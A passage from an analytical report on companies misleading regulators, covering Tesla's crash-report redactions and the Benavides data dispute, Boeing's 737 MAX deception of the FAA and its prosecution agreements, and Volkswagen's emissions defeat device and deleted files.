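Redacting crash narratives makes a misleading report harder to catch. An injured pedestrian or a police officer who read a narrative like Cruise's would notice that the dragging was missing, but nobody outside the agency can check Tesla's driver-assistance reports this way. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) traced three deaths through the federal records and established that Tesla's system was reported as engaged, but the redactions limited what else they could learn.

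Tesla has only recently become more open about its robotaxis. In May 2026 it removed the redactions from all 17 of its crash narratives. Until then it had been the only operator of driverless cars to redact every narrative. Waymo, which was already completing over a million trips a month in 2025, had not. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* concluded that the automated system was not at fault in most of the crashes. But remote human operators had been driving in at least two, as Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* noted, and the public had not known that.

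That comparison concerns openness to the public and does not establish that Waymo's reports are more complete. The order also does not require any company to report some of the worst incidents. The senators complained that NHTSA requires no report when a driverless car obstructs an emergency response without crashing, citing news coverage of five Waymo cars that blocked first responders during a shooting.

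### The missing data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

A Florida lawsuit showed the public much more about how Tesla handled the data from one crash. In April 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot went through an intersection in Key Largo at about 62 miles per hour while its driver looked for a dropped phone. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33 percent liable and awarded $243 million against it.

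The plaintiffs had spent years looking for the "collision snapshot", the car's record of what its cameras detected. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla immediately after the crash and marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard. About two months later, a Tesla technician gave a police investigator a thumb drive of data and told him it was corrupted. The technician later attested that he had never powered on the computer that held the snapshot, but Tesla withdrew this testimony after finding evidence against it.

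In May 2024 Tesla told the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida that it had searched for log data and had none beyond what it had already produced. That summer the plaintiffs recovered the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. In October a hacker working with them opened a copy of the computers' contents and within minutes found the key data and confirmation that Tesla's servers had received it. Tesla later acknowledged that it had the data all along.

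The plaintiffs' lawyers said Tesla's failure to produce the data must have been intentional. Tesla's lawyer admitted that the company had been "clumsy" but denied any impropriety, and argued that Tesla had no reason to hide a recording that showed the driver had time to react. Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that the failure was intentional, but she made Tesla reimburse the plaintiffs for the cost of retrieving the data.

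Tesla asked for a new trial, arguing in part that the evidence about the data was "highly prejudicial but irrelevant" (Fortune, 2025). Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal. Tesla's appeal is before the Eleventh Circuit, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a brief in July urging the court to throw out the verdict.

The case shows how hard intent is to prove, though it did not involve a misled regulator because the crash happened two years before NHTSA's order. Tesla had made a wrong statement in court, withdrawn an employee's testimony and failed to find data on its own servers. A judge in a civil case was still not persuaded that it had acted intentionally, and a prosecutor would have to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt.

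The verdict was also 486 times Cruise's criminal fine. Most of it was presumably for the crash itself, and it is unknown how much the missing data added, but Tesla complained that the evidence about that data had misled the jury. A company deciding whether to keep and hand over crash data may worry more about a lawsuit like this than about a false-record charge.

### Why there may be no charge

Tesla may have faced no charge simply because a late report is not a false one, and a genuine data fault would rule out the intent that the false-statement and false-record offences require. But some of its reports may be false without anyone who has access to the narratives noticing, or prosecutors may be investigating without saying so. They charged Cruise 13 months after its crash and generally have five years to bring a case. They also rarely announce that they have looked at a company and found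 nothing, so the lack of a charge does not clear Tesla.

Tesla disclosed in its annual report for 2022 that the Justice Department had requested documents about Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. Reuters reported in May 2024 that prosecutors were examining whether Tesla had misled consumers and investors about what the systems could do. A fraud case on that question could succeed or fail without settling whether Tesla's crash reports were honest.

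It is harder to tell whether the Cruise case affected Tesla. NHTSA's letters list the late reports by number, not date, so they do not show whether delays became rarer after November 2024. The Cruise case might have prompted Tesla to check its old data, but there is no public evidence that it did. Tesla did not change its blanket redaction of driver-assistance narratives.

NHTSA made little use of the threat of prosecution in this inquiry. Its October letter warned only of civil penalties and court orders. The agency was firmer in September 2026, in an unrelated inquiry into whether Tesla's new Cybercab meets federal safety standards. NHTSA's *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026) required a Tesla officer to swear that the answers were complete and correct, and warned that falsifying or withholding information could lead to up to 15 years in prison.

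## Boeing: the 737 MAX fraud case from 2021 to 2026

Boeing admitted that it had misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about flight-control software on the 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice in less than five months, killing 346 people. Unlike Cruise's false report, which described a crash, most of the misleading statements by Boeing's staff came before either crash, in 2016 and 2017, and were meant to get the plane approved with little extra pilot training. But the Justice Department charged a conspiracy that lasted until December 2018, which also covered a misleading account that Boeing gave the FAA after the first crash.

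The case ran from January 2021 to mid-2026. In that time Boeing made a deal with prosecutors, broke it, and made two more, so the case is useful evidence on whether such deals make a company more honest.

### What MCAS did

Boeing designed the 737 MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. Its engines were larger than those of the previous 737, and their position under the wings changed how the plane handled. In a very fast, tight, spiralling turn, the nose tended to pitch up. Airline pilots would not expect to fly such a turn with passengers on board, but it was part of certification, and the FAA could have refused to approve the plane. Boeing fixed the problem with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which worked in three steps:

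1. A sensor measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air.
2. If that angle was too high and the plane's speed was within a set range, MCAS switched on.
3. MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, which pushed the nose down automatically.

At first, MCAS could activate only between about 60 and 80 percent of the speed of sound, which limited it to the fast turns it was meant for. Boeing later lowered the bottom of that range to 20 percent, roughly 150 miles per hour near the ground. MCAS could then activate at almost any speed the plane flew, including around takeoff and landing, when a crew has little altitude in which to recover.

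*Boeing won't face a criminal conspiracy charge* (Yamat and Stengle, 2025) reported that in both crashes MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of faulty readings from a single sensor. Most pilots did not know the system existed.

### What the FAA's training specialists did not know

Two FAA groups had to approve the plane. One decided whether it was airworthy, and the other, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much training a 737 pilot needed before flying the new model. Boeing wanted "Level B" training, which a pilot could finish in a few hours on a tablet. "Level D" training would have required sessions in a full-flight simulator, which costs millions of dollars, and would have given airlines less reason to choose the MAX over the Airbus.

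Boeing accepted a detailed statement of facts as part of the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021). In June 2015, Boeing employees told the training group that MCAS could activate only in fast turns, as originally designed. When Boeing widened the range of conditions in which MCAS could activate, it told the airworthiness staff but not the training group. In August 2016, the training group provisionally approved Level B training, assuming Boeing would not significantly change the plane's systems.

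Two Boeing pilots were responsible for keeping the training group informed. The statement of facts does not name them, but the senior one was Mark Forkner. A jury later acquitted him, so the account of his conduct below relies on Boeing's admissions, and no court has found it proven.

On 15 November 2016 Forkner was flying a simulator when MCAS switched on at low speed. He messaged the second pilot that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The second pilot replied that it wasn't a lie because nobody had told them. The second pilot was probably right at the time, since their description had become false because of a change they hadn't heard about. The crime Boeing admitted began when both men knew about the change and still let the training group rely on the old description.

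When an FAA employee asked Forkner about the simulator session, Forkner kept quiet about what he had seen. A week after the session, he edited the FAA's draft training report to delete references to MCAS, saying it operated "outside normal operating envelope". He asked again in January 2017 for the deletion. The FAA agreed, and neither its July 2017 report nor the manuals for US airlines mentioned MCAS.

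The motive was to protect the Level B training decision. Days before the simulator session, Forkner had emailed colleagues about a different change to the flight controls, warning that telling regulators about a new difference would be a "huge threat" to Level B.

A developer that keeps changing its software can easily end up in the same position as these two pilots. Its first briefing to the regulator is honest, but the product then changes and nobody who talks to the regulator is told. The legal risk becomes serious once someone who talks to the regulator finds out. Boeing could also make a version of Cruise's argument, because other FAA staff already knew about the wider range. Prosecutors counted that in Boeing's favour when they decided how closely to supervise the company, but they still charged it.

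Charging a conspiracy to defraud also let prosecutors avoid an argument over whether each sentence the pilots wrote was literally false. Much of what they wrote was a half-truth. For example, the FAA had agreed to leave MCAS out, and Forkner reminded it of that without mentioning that the reason for agreeing no longer held.

### What Boeing told the FAA between the crashes

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The training group then learned that MCAS had activated during the flight and, for the first time, that it worked at low speed.

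Boeing looked into what its two pilots had told the group. Forkner had left for an airline by then, and the second pilot had taken over his job. That pilot falsely told an FAA employee that he had not previously known about the wider range. He also caused Boeing to give the FAA a presentation stating that the two sides had "discussed and agreed on" removing MCAS from the training report. The presentation left out that the FAA had agreed based on wrong information, and he had not disclosed the messages from 2016.

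This part of the case most closely resembles a misdescribed incident report. Boeing had to explain a failure to its regulator, and the explanation depended on an employee who had strong reasons to hide his own part in it. He knew what the account left out, whereas the paralegal who wrote Cruise's report didn't know about the dragging.

It is hard to say whether a candid account would have prevented the second crash. The FAA already knew by then how MCAS behaved and was evaluating changes Boeing had proposed. The lies after the Lion Air crash mostly hid which of Boeing's pilots had known what, and when. The MAX kept flying, and on 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after takeoff, killing 157 people. The United States grounded the MAX three days later, and the worldwide grounding lasted 20 months.

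### The 2021 agreement

The Justice Department charged Boeing on 7 January 2021 and filed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement the same day. Headlines put the agreement's value at $2.5 billion. The table compares it with the agreement that replaced it four years later, the Justice Department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025).

| | January 2021 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $243.6 million | Another $243.6 million |
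| Families of the dead | $500 million | Another $444.5 million |
| Airlines | $1.77 billion, less what Boeing had already paid them | Nothing |
| Boeing's own compliance, safety and quality programmes | No set amount | At least $455 million, counting spending since July 2024 |
| Total | $2.51 billion | $1.14 billion |
| Who checks on Boeing | Boeing reports on itself | Boeing and a consultant it chooses |

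The fine made up less than a tenth of the 2021 total. Most of the rest was compensation to airlines for losses from the grounding, and Boeing could subtract whatever it had already paid them. The fine equalled Boeing's estimated savings from avoiding simulator training and was the lowest that the sentencing guidelines recommended. A fine that only takes back the gain would not deter a company that expected to get away with the fraud some of the time, although the grounding and the payments to families cost Boeing far more than the fine.

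Boeing got no credit for self-disclosure. It got only partial credit for cooperating because its response had frustrated the investigation for the first six months. Prosecutors still decided against an outside monitor, reasoning that the misconduct was not widespread, that senior managers had not helped with it, and that Boeing had already reorganised its engineers and the pilots who dealt with the FAA.

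Two of Boeing's promises became important later. It had to maintain a programme to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations, and it had to tell prosecutors promptly about any evidence that its employees had defrauded the FAA or an airline.

Prosecutors had negotiated the agreement without consulting the victims' families. When a representative of some of the families contacted the Justice Department in February 2020, it replied that Boeing was not under criminal investigation. It later apologised for what it called an inadvertent miscommunication. In 2023 Reed O'Connor, the federal judge in Fort Worth handling the case, ruled that prosecutors had violated the Crime Victims' Rights Act, which entitles victims to confer with them. He also ruled that he had no power to change the agreement.

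### Forkner's acquittal

Prosecutors tried Forkner separately for fraud, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022. His main defence was that he was a scapegoat for failures throughout Boeing.

Boeing had signed a document stating that Forkner conspired to deceive the FAA, but the jury acquitted him of the charges it considered. These outcomes are legally consistent because the charges differed and Boeing had promised not to dispute the facts, while Forkner could dispute everything. A company may sign such a statement because it would rather pay than go to trial, regardless of how a jury might judge the evidence, so an admission in a settlement is weaker proof of what an individual did than it seems.

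The department later told the court that it lacked the evidence to charge anyone besides the two pilots with taking part in the conspiracy, or to charge Boeing with a crime that had the deaths as an element. Anyone at Boeing who deals with a regulator could conclude that prosecutors go after the person who wrote the messages, and that the more senior people who wanted Level B, and who according to Forkner were "VERY happy" to get it, had much less to fear.

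### The door plug and the breach

On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. FlightGlobal reported that a manufacturing defect caused the failure. On 14 May, the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to build an adequate anti-fraud programme.

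The published reasons concern the way Boeing built planes and kept records of the work. They do not mention the door plug. Before Boeing delivers a MAX to a US customer, one of its employees certifies to the FAA that the plane is safe and matches its approved design. That employee relies on the factory's records, and prosecutors found three weaknesses in how Boeing handled them:

- Mechanics often did jobs out of order. Boeing's own risk assessments had identified this as a way that an unsafe plane could leave the factory, but executives gave priority to keeping planes moving.
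- Workers who removed a part sometimes failed to record it, so nobody could verify that someone had put it back properly.
- Workers stamped jobs as complete when they had not met the requirements. Boeing had received hundreds of internal reports about stamping, and it responded with training but did not test sufficiently whether the training worked.

Prosecutors had the sole right to decide whether Boeing had breached the agreement. This made it easy to declare a breach, but deciding how to respond to one was harder.

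### A rejected guilty plea, then no prosecution

Boeing first agreed to plead guilty. Under the July 2024 deal, according to JURIST's *Boeing will plead guilty to fraud conspiracy in US criminal case* (2024), it would have paid another $243.6 million, spent at least $455 million on compliance and safety, and accepted an independent monitor. O'Connor rejected the deal on 5 December 2024, partly because it let Boeing veto the government's choice of monitor.

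Judge O'Connor had rejected the plea deal because its monitor was not independent enough. He then scheduled a trial, and the Justice Department, now under the Trump administration, resumed negotiations with Boeing. In May 2025 it signed the non-prosecution agreement and asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge. Boeing still had to admit the conspiracy, but it would have no conviction and no monitor, only a compliance consultant that it would choose itself and that would report to prosecutors.

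The agreement also contained an unusual clause. If O'Connor refused to dismiss the charge, prosecutors promised not to pursue it anyway.

### The argument over the 2025 agreement

The department's best arguments were about money. It had concluded that it could prove a gain of no more than $243.6 million, and the law caps the fine at twice the gain. On those figures, the most a court could impose was $487.2 million, nearly a thousand times what Cruise paid. Boeing would have paid all of it with the second payment, so a conviction could not have increased the fine.

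The agreement also guaranteed compensation for the families. In the Justice Department's *Government's Consolidated Reply in Support of Its Rule 48(a) Motion to Dismiss* (2025), prosecutors said that experts had spent more than 3,000 hours estimating the families' losses, and that after a trial the court might have found the losses too complex to calculate and awarded nothing. Under the agreement, each victim's estate would get about $1.28 million, on top of earlier payments from Boeing.

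The families of more than 110 victims supported the deal, supported settling in general, or did not object, according to the Justice Department's *Government Status Report and Consent Motion to Continue* (2025). One relative wrote that his grief came back every time the case was discussed in court. The formal objections covered the families of 29 victims, but Yamat and Stengle put the number of opposed families at nearly 100.

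Prosecutors thought a monitor was no longer necessary. They pointed out that the FAA had stationed full-time inspectors at Boeing's major plants since the door-plug accident, and that Boeing had improved its compliance programme.

The objecting families focused on accountability and wanted a public trial for its own sake. Their lawyers argued in *Objection and Memorandum of Recognized Crime Victims' Representatives* (Burns, Nicholson and colleagues, 2025) that prosecutors faced no real risk at trial because Boeing had already signed a confession. They called the clause about ignoring the judge's ruling an attempt to get around the court. Prosecutors doubted that a trial would give the families what they wanted. The motion to dismiss attributed the families' objections to a presumption about how much the government would present at trial, according to AirlineGeeks' *DOJ Motions to Dismiss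 737 MAX Lawsuit* (2025).

O'Connor sided with the families on most of this. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) for the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, he called the department's claim of trial risk "unserious", since Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed an admission to every element of the crime. He also rejected Forkner's acquittal as evidence of that risk, because Forkner's defence that he was the company's scapegoat would not help Boeing.

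He seems right about the verdict, though part of his reasoning is shaky. He wrote that the agreed facts targeted Boeing's corporate culture, but they describe the acts of two pilots, and in 2021 the department had expressly found that the misconduct was not widespread. The 2021 agreement is a better reason. In it, Boeing promised that if it was ever prosecuted, it would not contradict facts that it accepted as proof beyond reasonable doubt, so it would have had almost no defense at trial.

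O'Connor's most damaging point was that the department had first trusted Boeing to reform itself, then found that it had failed and insisted on an independent monitor, and now proposed to rely on a consultant Boeing picked. The department answered that a year had passed and Boeing had made progress. That may be so, but Boeing had also made what prosecutors called considerable improvements during the first agreement, and they still found that it had breached that agreement.

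Prosecutors got about as much money as they could have, but they gave up the conviction and the monitor without a convincing reason. The monitor was the bigger loss for honest reporting, because Boeing had already spent three years reporting on its own compliance, and serious gaps remained at the end.

### Why the judge could not refuse

O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025, although he thought the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability". A judge's power depends on the kind of deal prosecutors choose.

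| What prosecutors do | What the judge can do | What happened to Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| Defer a prosecution | Cannot review or rewrite the terms | O'Connor left the 2021 agreement in place |
| Agree a guilty plea with a fixed sentence | Can reject the deal | O'Connor rejected it |
| Agree not to prosecute | Has no say in the agreement | Prosecutors signed without asking him |
| Drop a charge already filed | Can refuse only in narrow cases | O'Connor granted the request |

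Federal prosecutors need the court's permission to drop a charge, but the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, gives judges little room to refuse. A judge must presume that prosecutors are acting in good faith. He can refuse if they have betrayed the public interest, for instance by taking a bribe, or by dropping a case because they dislike the victim or want to attend a social event. He can't refuse because he thinks the decision is bad, and the Fifth Circuit had reversed a judge who did so in a similar case. O'Connor wrote that "poor discretion may not be countered with judicial overreach".

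Paul Cassell, who represented some of the families, thought O'Connor had given up his power to refuse the dismissal. In *Judge O'Connor Grants the Government's Motion to Dismiss the Conspiracy Charge* (2025), published on The Volokh Conspiracy, he noted that the Fifth Circuit's precedents allow a judge to refuse a dismissal that is "clearly contrary to manifest public interest". If that phrase covers only bad faith, it protects very little. But refusing would not have achieved much either, because under the same precedents a court cannot make prosecutors try a case, and here they had promised in writing not to.

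The families appealed. On 31 March 2026, a three-judge Fifth Circuit panel held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that prosecutors had properly conferred with the families about the 2025 deal. Prosecutors had held a video call with them two weeks before signing. The families also argued that it was now too late to charge Boeing again if it broke the new agreement. The court disagreed because the original charge was still pending when Boeing signed.

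Prosecutors made the 2021 agreement with Boeing without informing the families. The families got no remedy for this, because Boeing's breach had released prosecutors from the agreement and made any challenge to it pointless.

The court held that the victims' rights law gave it no jurisdiction to review whether dropping the case was in the public interest, so it never decided that question. Insurance Journal nevertheless reported that the court had upheld the dismissal. Nobody else was going to raise the question, since both parties wanted the case dismissed. According to the Justice Department's record of the case, the court denied a rehearing and issued an amended opinion on 22 May, and its ruling took effect on 18 June.

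In *Boeing DPA Drama Comes To A Close*, the defence lawyer Sack (2025) thought the case showed how much discretion prosecutors have over companies and how little judges can review it. This affects how much a company will fear breaching an agreement, because a breach leads to a second negotiation with prosecutors, perhaps under a different administration, and not automatically to a trial.

### Was Boeing more honest after 2021?

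The record after 2021 contains much more about bad manufacturing than about lying. The door plug is evidence of poor quality control, which can cause dangerous defects without anyone concealing them, and a company that builds excellent planes can still lie about its software.

Boeing made real changes to how it dealt with the FAA. It had appointed its first global chief compliance officer in 2020, and during the agreement it introduced procedures for formal communication with regulators and mandatory training on transparency with them. Prosecutors described these changes as a direct response to the MCAS deception. When they declared the breach, they faulted Boeing for not controlling the risk that its certifications could be false, but did not accuse it of deceiving the FAA in the same way again.

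False factory stamps are a problem of both quality and honesty. If a worker stamps an unfinished job as done, Boeing may certify the plane to the FAA on the basis of a false record, even though the person signing the certificate believes the record is true. In April 2024 Boeing told prosecutors about false stamping at its 787 plant in South Carolina. The workers involved did not understand the stamping rules and had not received effective training. An intent to deceive the FAA is therefore unlikely, but the regulator would still have received assurances based on false records.

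That disclosure is the best evidence that the 2021 agreement made Boeing more candid. Boeing told prosecutors about false records in its own factories, whereas it had not told them about the MCAS messages before they investigated. But the agreement required Boeing to report evidence of fraud promptly, and the disclosure came three months after the door-plug accident, while prosecutors were deciding whether to declare a breach. We don't know when Boeing discovered the false stamps, or whether it would have reported them without that pressure.

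Prosecutors then cited the false stamping, which Boeing itself had disclosed, among their reasons for finding a breach. Boeing would have been in much worse trouble if prosecutors had learned about it from somebody else, but a compliance officer at another company might still conclude that disclosure backfires.

There is also some evidence against Boeing. In September 2025 the FAA proposed a $3.1 million fine for a series of safety violations, including interference with the independence of safety officials. If the FAA is right, Boeing put pressure on people whose job was to judge its planes independently, which would keep the regulator from getting honest answers. This allegation bears much more directly on Boeing's candour than a loose door plug does.

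Most of what outsiders know about Boeing's candour since 2021 comes from Boeing and from prosecutors who relied on its reports. A monitor might have supplied a separate account. The consultant's work lasts at least two years from the signing of the 2025 agreement, until the end of May 2027 or later. Within 30 days after that, Boeing's chief executive must certify to prosecutors that the company has reported every allegation it learned of involving fraud on a regulator. Boeing has already agreed that this certificate is material under the false-statement offence, so if it is false, prosecutors will not have to argue that it mattered.

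## Volkswagen: emissions cheating and lies to regulators

Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen (VW) sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that cleaned up the exhaust only during official tests. In 2014, independent testers found that two of its cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, and regulators asked VW why. Its engineers knew the reason but gave false explanations for about sixteen months. This part of the case closely resembles a misdescribed incident report, because the regulators had evidence that a product was failing and depended on the company to explain it.

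In 2017 VW pleaded guilty to three felonies and paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion, 5,600 times what Cruise paid. If any prosecution could deter other companies from lying to regulators, this one should have. The later cases of Fiat Chrysler and the truck maker Hino give some idea of whether it did.

### How the software cheated

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), a harmful group of pollutants. US limits on NOx became much stricter from model year 2007. According to the statement of facts in the Justice Department's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, which VW accepted as true, managers in engine development realised in 2006 that they could not build a diesel that both met the new limits and appealed to enough American customers, and they decided to cheat on the emissions test.

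US law bans "defeat devices", which are features that weaken a car's pollution controls in ordinary driving without an accepted reason, such as protecting the engine from damage. VW's defeat device was software, and it exploited the predictability of the official test:

1. Regulators test a car on a dynamometer, a kind of treadmill for cars, and run it through a published sequence of speeds.
2. The software checked whether the car was following one of those sequences.
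3. If it was, the pollution controls worked properly and the car passed. If not, the software cut them back, and the car emitted up to 35 times the legal limit.

In 2012, parts began to fail in customers' cars. VW's engineers suspected that the cars were getting stuck in test mode on the road, which put too much stress on the exhaust system. They made the cheating software better at detecting tests. Cars would now start in road mode and switch to test mode only when the software detected a test. The software would also check the steering wheel, which isn't turned during a dynamometer test. VW installed the new version in cars already on the road during maintenance, and told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement.

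Audi, which VW owns, cheated differently with its larger 3-litre engine. Cars with that engine clean their exhaust by injecting a urea solution, and they injected less of it outside tests. This let Audi fit a smaller urea tank, which left more room in the trunk.

Employees objected several times. When engineers took their concerns to the head of engine development in November 2006, he told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught. Another manager overrode objections in 2007, and a third approved the steering-wheel feature in 2013 after staff again raised concerns. In July 2012, two managers who had just been shown how the software worked told the engineers to destroy the document that explained it. So when regulators started asking questions in 2014, several senior people had personal reasons to keep the software secret.

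### The road tests

Researchers exposed VW's cheating by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, wanted to show European lawmakers that diesels could run cleanly, and thought that cars sold under the strict American limits would prove it, according to a timeline from CAFEE (2019), the emissions research centre at West Virginia University. The ICCT hired the centre to test some of these cars, with a grant that press reports put at about $50,000.

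Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) tested a VW Jetta, a VW Passat and a BMW X5 in California for *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, which does not name the makes. They measured each car's exhaust with a portable device on board while driving it along five routes, including a highway into Los Angeles, city streets in San Diego and San Francisco, and a mountain road. They also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. California's regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), tested the two VWs in its own laboratory.

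| Car | NOx on the five road routes | NOx in CARB's laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit | Less than half the limit |
| BMW X5 | At or below the limit, except about 10 times over it on the mountain road | Not tested |

The researchers had checked the cars for fault codes and found none. They had also measured the road emissions with warm engines, which should have lowered the readings, because diesels usually pollute more just after a cold start. The report did not accuse anybody of cheating, and warned against drawing conclusions beyond the three cars. But the gap was so large that CARB and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked VW to explain it.

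### Sixteen months of false explanations

VW knew the results by March 2014, two months before the university delivered its final report. Its engineers set up a task force to handle the regulators' questions. In April the task force gave a manager responsible for product safety a presentation that covered what VW might have to pay, including fines for each car, if regulators discovered the defeat device. VW managers then decided to conceal the device while appearing to cooperate.

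So VW considered the penalties and chose to lie. The maximum civil penalty was $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for the 482,000 cars in the EPA's first accusation. VW does not seem to have expected anything like that. When shareholders later sued, it argued partly that the largest comparable fine had been $100 million for about 1.1 million cars, or some $91 per car. That argument served VW's interests, but it is plausible, and if it is true, years of mild settlements had made the maximum penalty hard to believe. By 2014 VW also had years of fraud to admit, so telling the truth would certainly have led to penalties that another lie might avoid.

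On 1 October 2014 VW staff gave CARB false reasons for the gap, including driving patterns and technical problems. In December VW announced a voluntary recall to fix the cars with new software. According to the EPA's later notice of violation, CARB tested the repaired cars and found only a limited benefit. CARB then widened its tests to find the cause, and none of VW's explanations accounted for the results. The recall gave VW several more months, and a regulator without a laboratory might have ended its inquiry there.

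Audi also gained time by misleading CARB. In January 2015 CARB refused to approve the 2016 models with the larger engine until Audi confirmed that they did not have the same problem. On 24 March Audi's staff falsely assured CARB that they did not, and CARB approved the cars the next day.

VW's deception finally failed because regulators refused to approve its 2016 models with the smaller engine, which VW could not sell without approval. On 5 August 2015 two VW employees met a CARB official in Traverse City, Michigan, and still did not mention the software. On 18 August managers in Germany approved a script that would have kept the software secret at another meeting in California. The next day one of the employees at that meeting disobeyed and told CARB that some of the cars treated their exhaust differently on a dynamometer than on the road.

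VW formally admitted to the defeat device on 3 September, though the manager who made the admission pretended that he had not known about it before. On 2 November the EPA accused VW of using a defeat device in its larger engines as well, and VW publicly denied the same day that it had installed any forbidden software in them. Audi conceded 17 days later that there was a defeat device, and made further admissions in May and July 2016. When VW issued its denial, it was already under criminal investigation and its chief executive had resigned, which suggests that an investigation may not quickly make a company candid.

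### The deleted files

In August 2015, VW's American lawyers prepared a litigation hold, an instruction to employees to keep any documents that might be relevant to a legal case. An in-house lawyer in Germany told engineers that the hold was coming and that they should check what documents they had. Several took this as advice to delete files before the hold took effect, and did so.

About 40 employees of VW and Audi deleted thousands of documents. At least two asked colleagues at an outside engineering firm to delete theirs. One manager obtained a hard drive containing other managers' emails and later told his assistant to throw it away. At a meeting on 15 September, after VW had already confessed to regulators, an employee asked what to do with new documents that might harm the company. A lawyer answered that attendees should keep new data on USB drives and save only final versions to VW's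 system, and only if necessary.

VW recovered many of the files and told prosecutors about the deletions, which were the only part of its conduct that it disclosed before prosecutors found out. Neither Boeing nor Cruise faced an obstruction charge over destroyed evidence. The VW case illustrates the risk that some people will try to destroy evidence if they are threatened with prosecution when a secret is about to come out.

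### The guilty plea and the fine

VW pleaded guilty in March 2017 in Detroit to three felonies:

- Conspiracy to defraud the United States, commit wire fraud and violate the Clean Air Act. This covered the lies to the EPA and to customers.
- Obstruction of justice, for the deleted documents. The statute was § 1512(c), which covers destroying records to keep them out of an official proceeding.
- Importing goods by means of false statements. Every car carried a label stating that it met US emissions rules.

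The way prosecutors arrived at $2.8 billion shows how much a company can save by cooperating late and paying its victims.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Estimated loss, halved because both sides risked losing at trial | $8.5 billion |
| Doubled, the lowest multiple for a company this culpable | $17.1 billion |
| Less about 20 percent for cooperating | About $13.7 billion |
| Less $11 billion for payments to car owners and an environmental fund | About $2.7 billion |
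| Agreed fine | $2.8 billion |

The deletions probably cost VW a great deal, because they added three points to its culpability score under the sentencing guidelines. Without them, the lowest multiple would have been 1.6, and the same calculation would have left nothing to pay after the $11 billion credit. This is only a rough indication, since prosecutors would have been very unlikely to accept a fine of zero, but it suggests that hiding the evidence was a much worse decision than it looked to the people doing it. VW also got no credit for self-disclosure, because it disclosed nothing about the fraud until it had little choice.

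Civil claims cost VW more than the criminal case did. The Justice Department announced that VW paid $1.5 billion to settle the government's environmental, customs and financial claims. A separate settlement over cars with smaller engines was worth up to $14.7 billion, according to the EPA's *Announcements for Volkswagen Violations*. *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal* (Connor, 2025) reported that VW estimated the worldwide cost at more than €30 billion. The criminal fine was less than a tenth of that total, about the same share as in Boeing's 2021 agreement. VW could afford the fine, since it had $33 billion in cash when it pleaded guilty, according to the Los Angeles Times (2017).

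VW also had to accept an independent monitor for three years. VW could propose three candidates, but prosecutors chose among them and could reject them all. The monitor had to report any new defeat device or materially false statement to a US agency, and in serious cases go straight to prosecutors without telling VW first. This arrangement was much stronger than Boeing's in 2025, when Boeing selected its own consultant. The monitor finished in 2020. Its reports to prosecutors are confidential, so outsiders can't easily judge whether VW became more honest.

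IAV, the engineering firm that had worked on the software with VW, also pleaded guilty. Under its plea agreement, it paid $35 million, the most prosecutors thought it could afford.

### Who went to prison

The Justice Department charged six VW executives and employees on the day it announced the company's plea deal, according to the department's case page, *United States v. Volkswagen*. Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States, so most of the accused stayed in Germany. Only two VW employees have served prison sentences in the United States.

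James Liang, an engineer who had helped to develop the software, pleaded guilty in September 2016 and cooperated with prosecutors. The judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison. Oliver Schmidt had run the Michigan office that dealt with environmental regulators for VW, and was one of the two employees at the meeting in Traverse City. The FBI arrested him at Miami airport in January 2017. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to seven years, though he told the judge that VW had misused him and that managers had approved what he was to say at the meeting. He may well have been right about the managers, but his sentence is still the best evidence in any of the cases so far that an employee who misleads a regulator can be punished personally.

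German courts have been slower and mostly more lenient. In May 2025, after nearly four years of hearings, the regional court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers of fraud.

| Defendant | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Jens Hadler, head of diesel engine development from 2007 to 2011 | 4 years 6 months in prison |
| Hanno Jelden, former head of drive electronics | 2 years 7 months in prison |
| A former department head | 1 year 10 months, suspended |
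| A former member of the VW brand's development board, the most senior of the four | 1 year 3 months, suspended |

Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025) put the damage to drivers at €2.1 billion. The four are appealing, so the verdicts are not final. According to the trade paper Automobilwoche, they see themselves as scapegoats. Forkner also made that argument in his defence in the Boeing case. The claim is more convincing in the VW case in one respect, because the most senior of the four received the lightest sentence.

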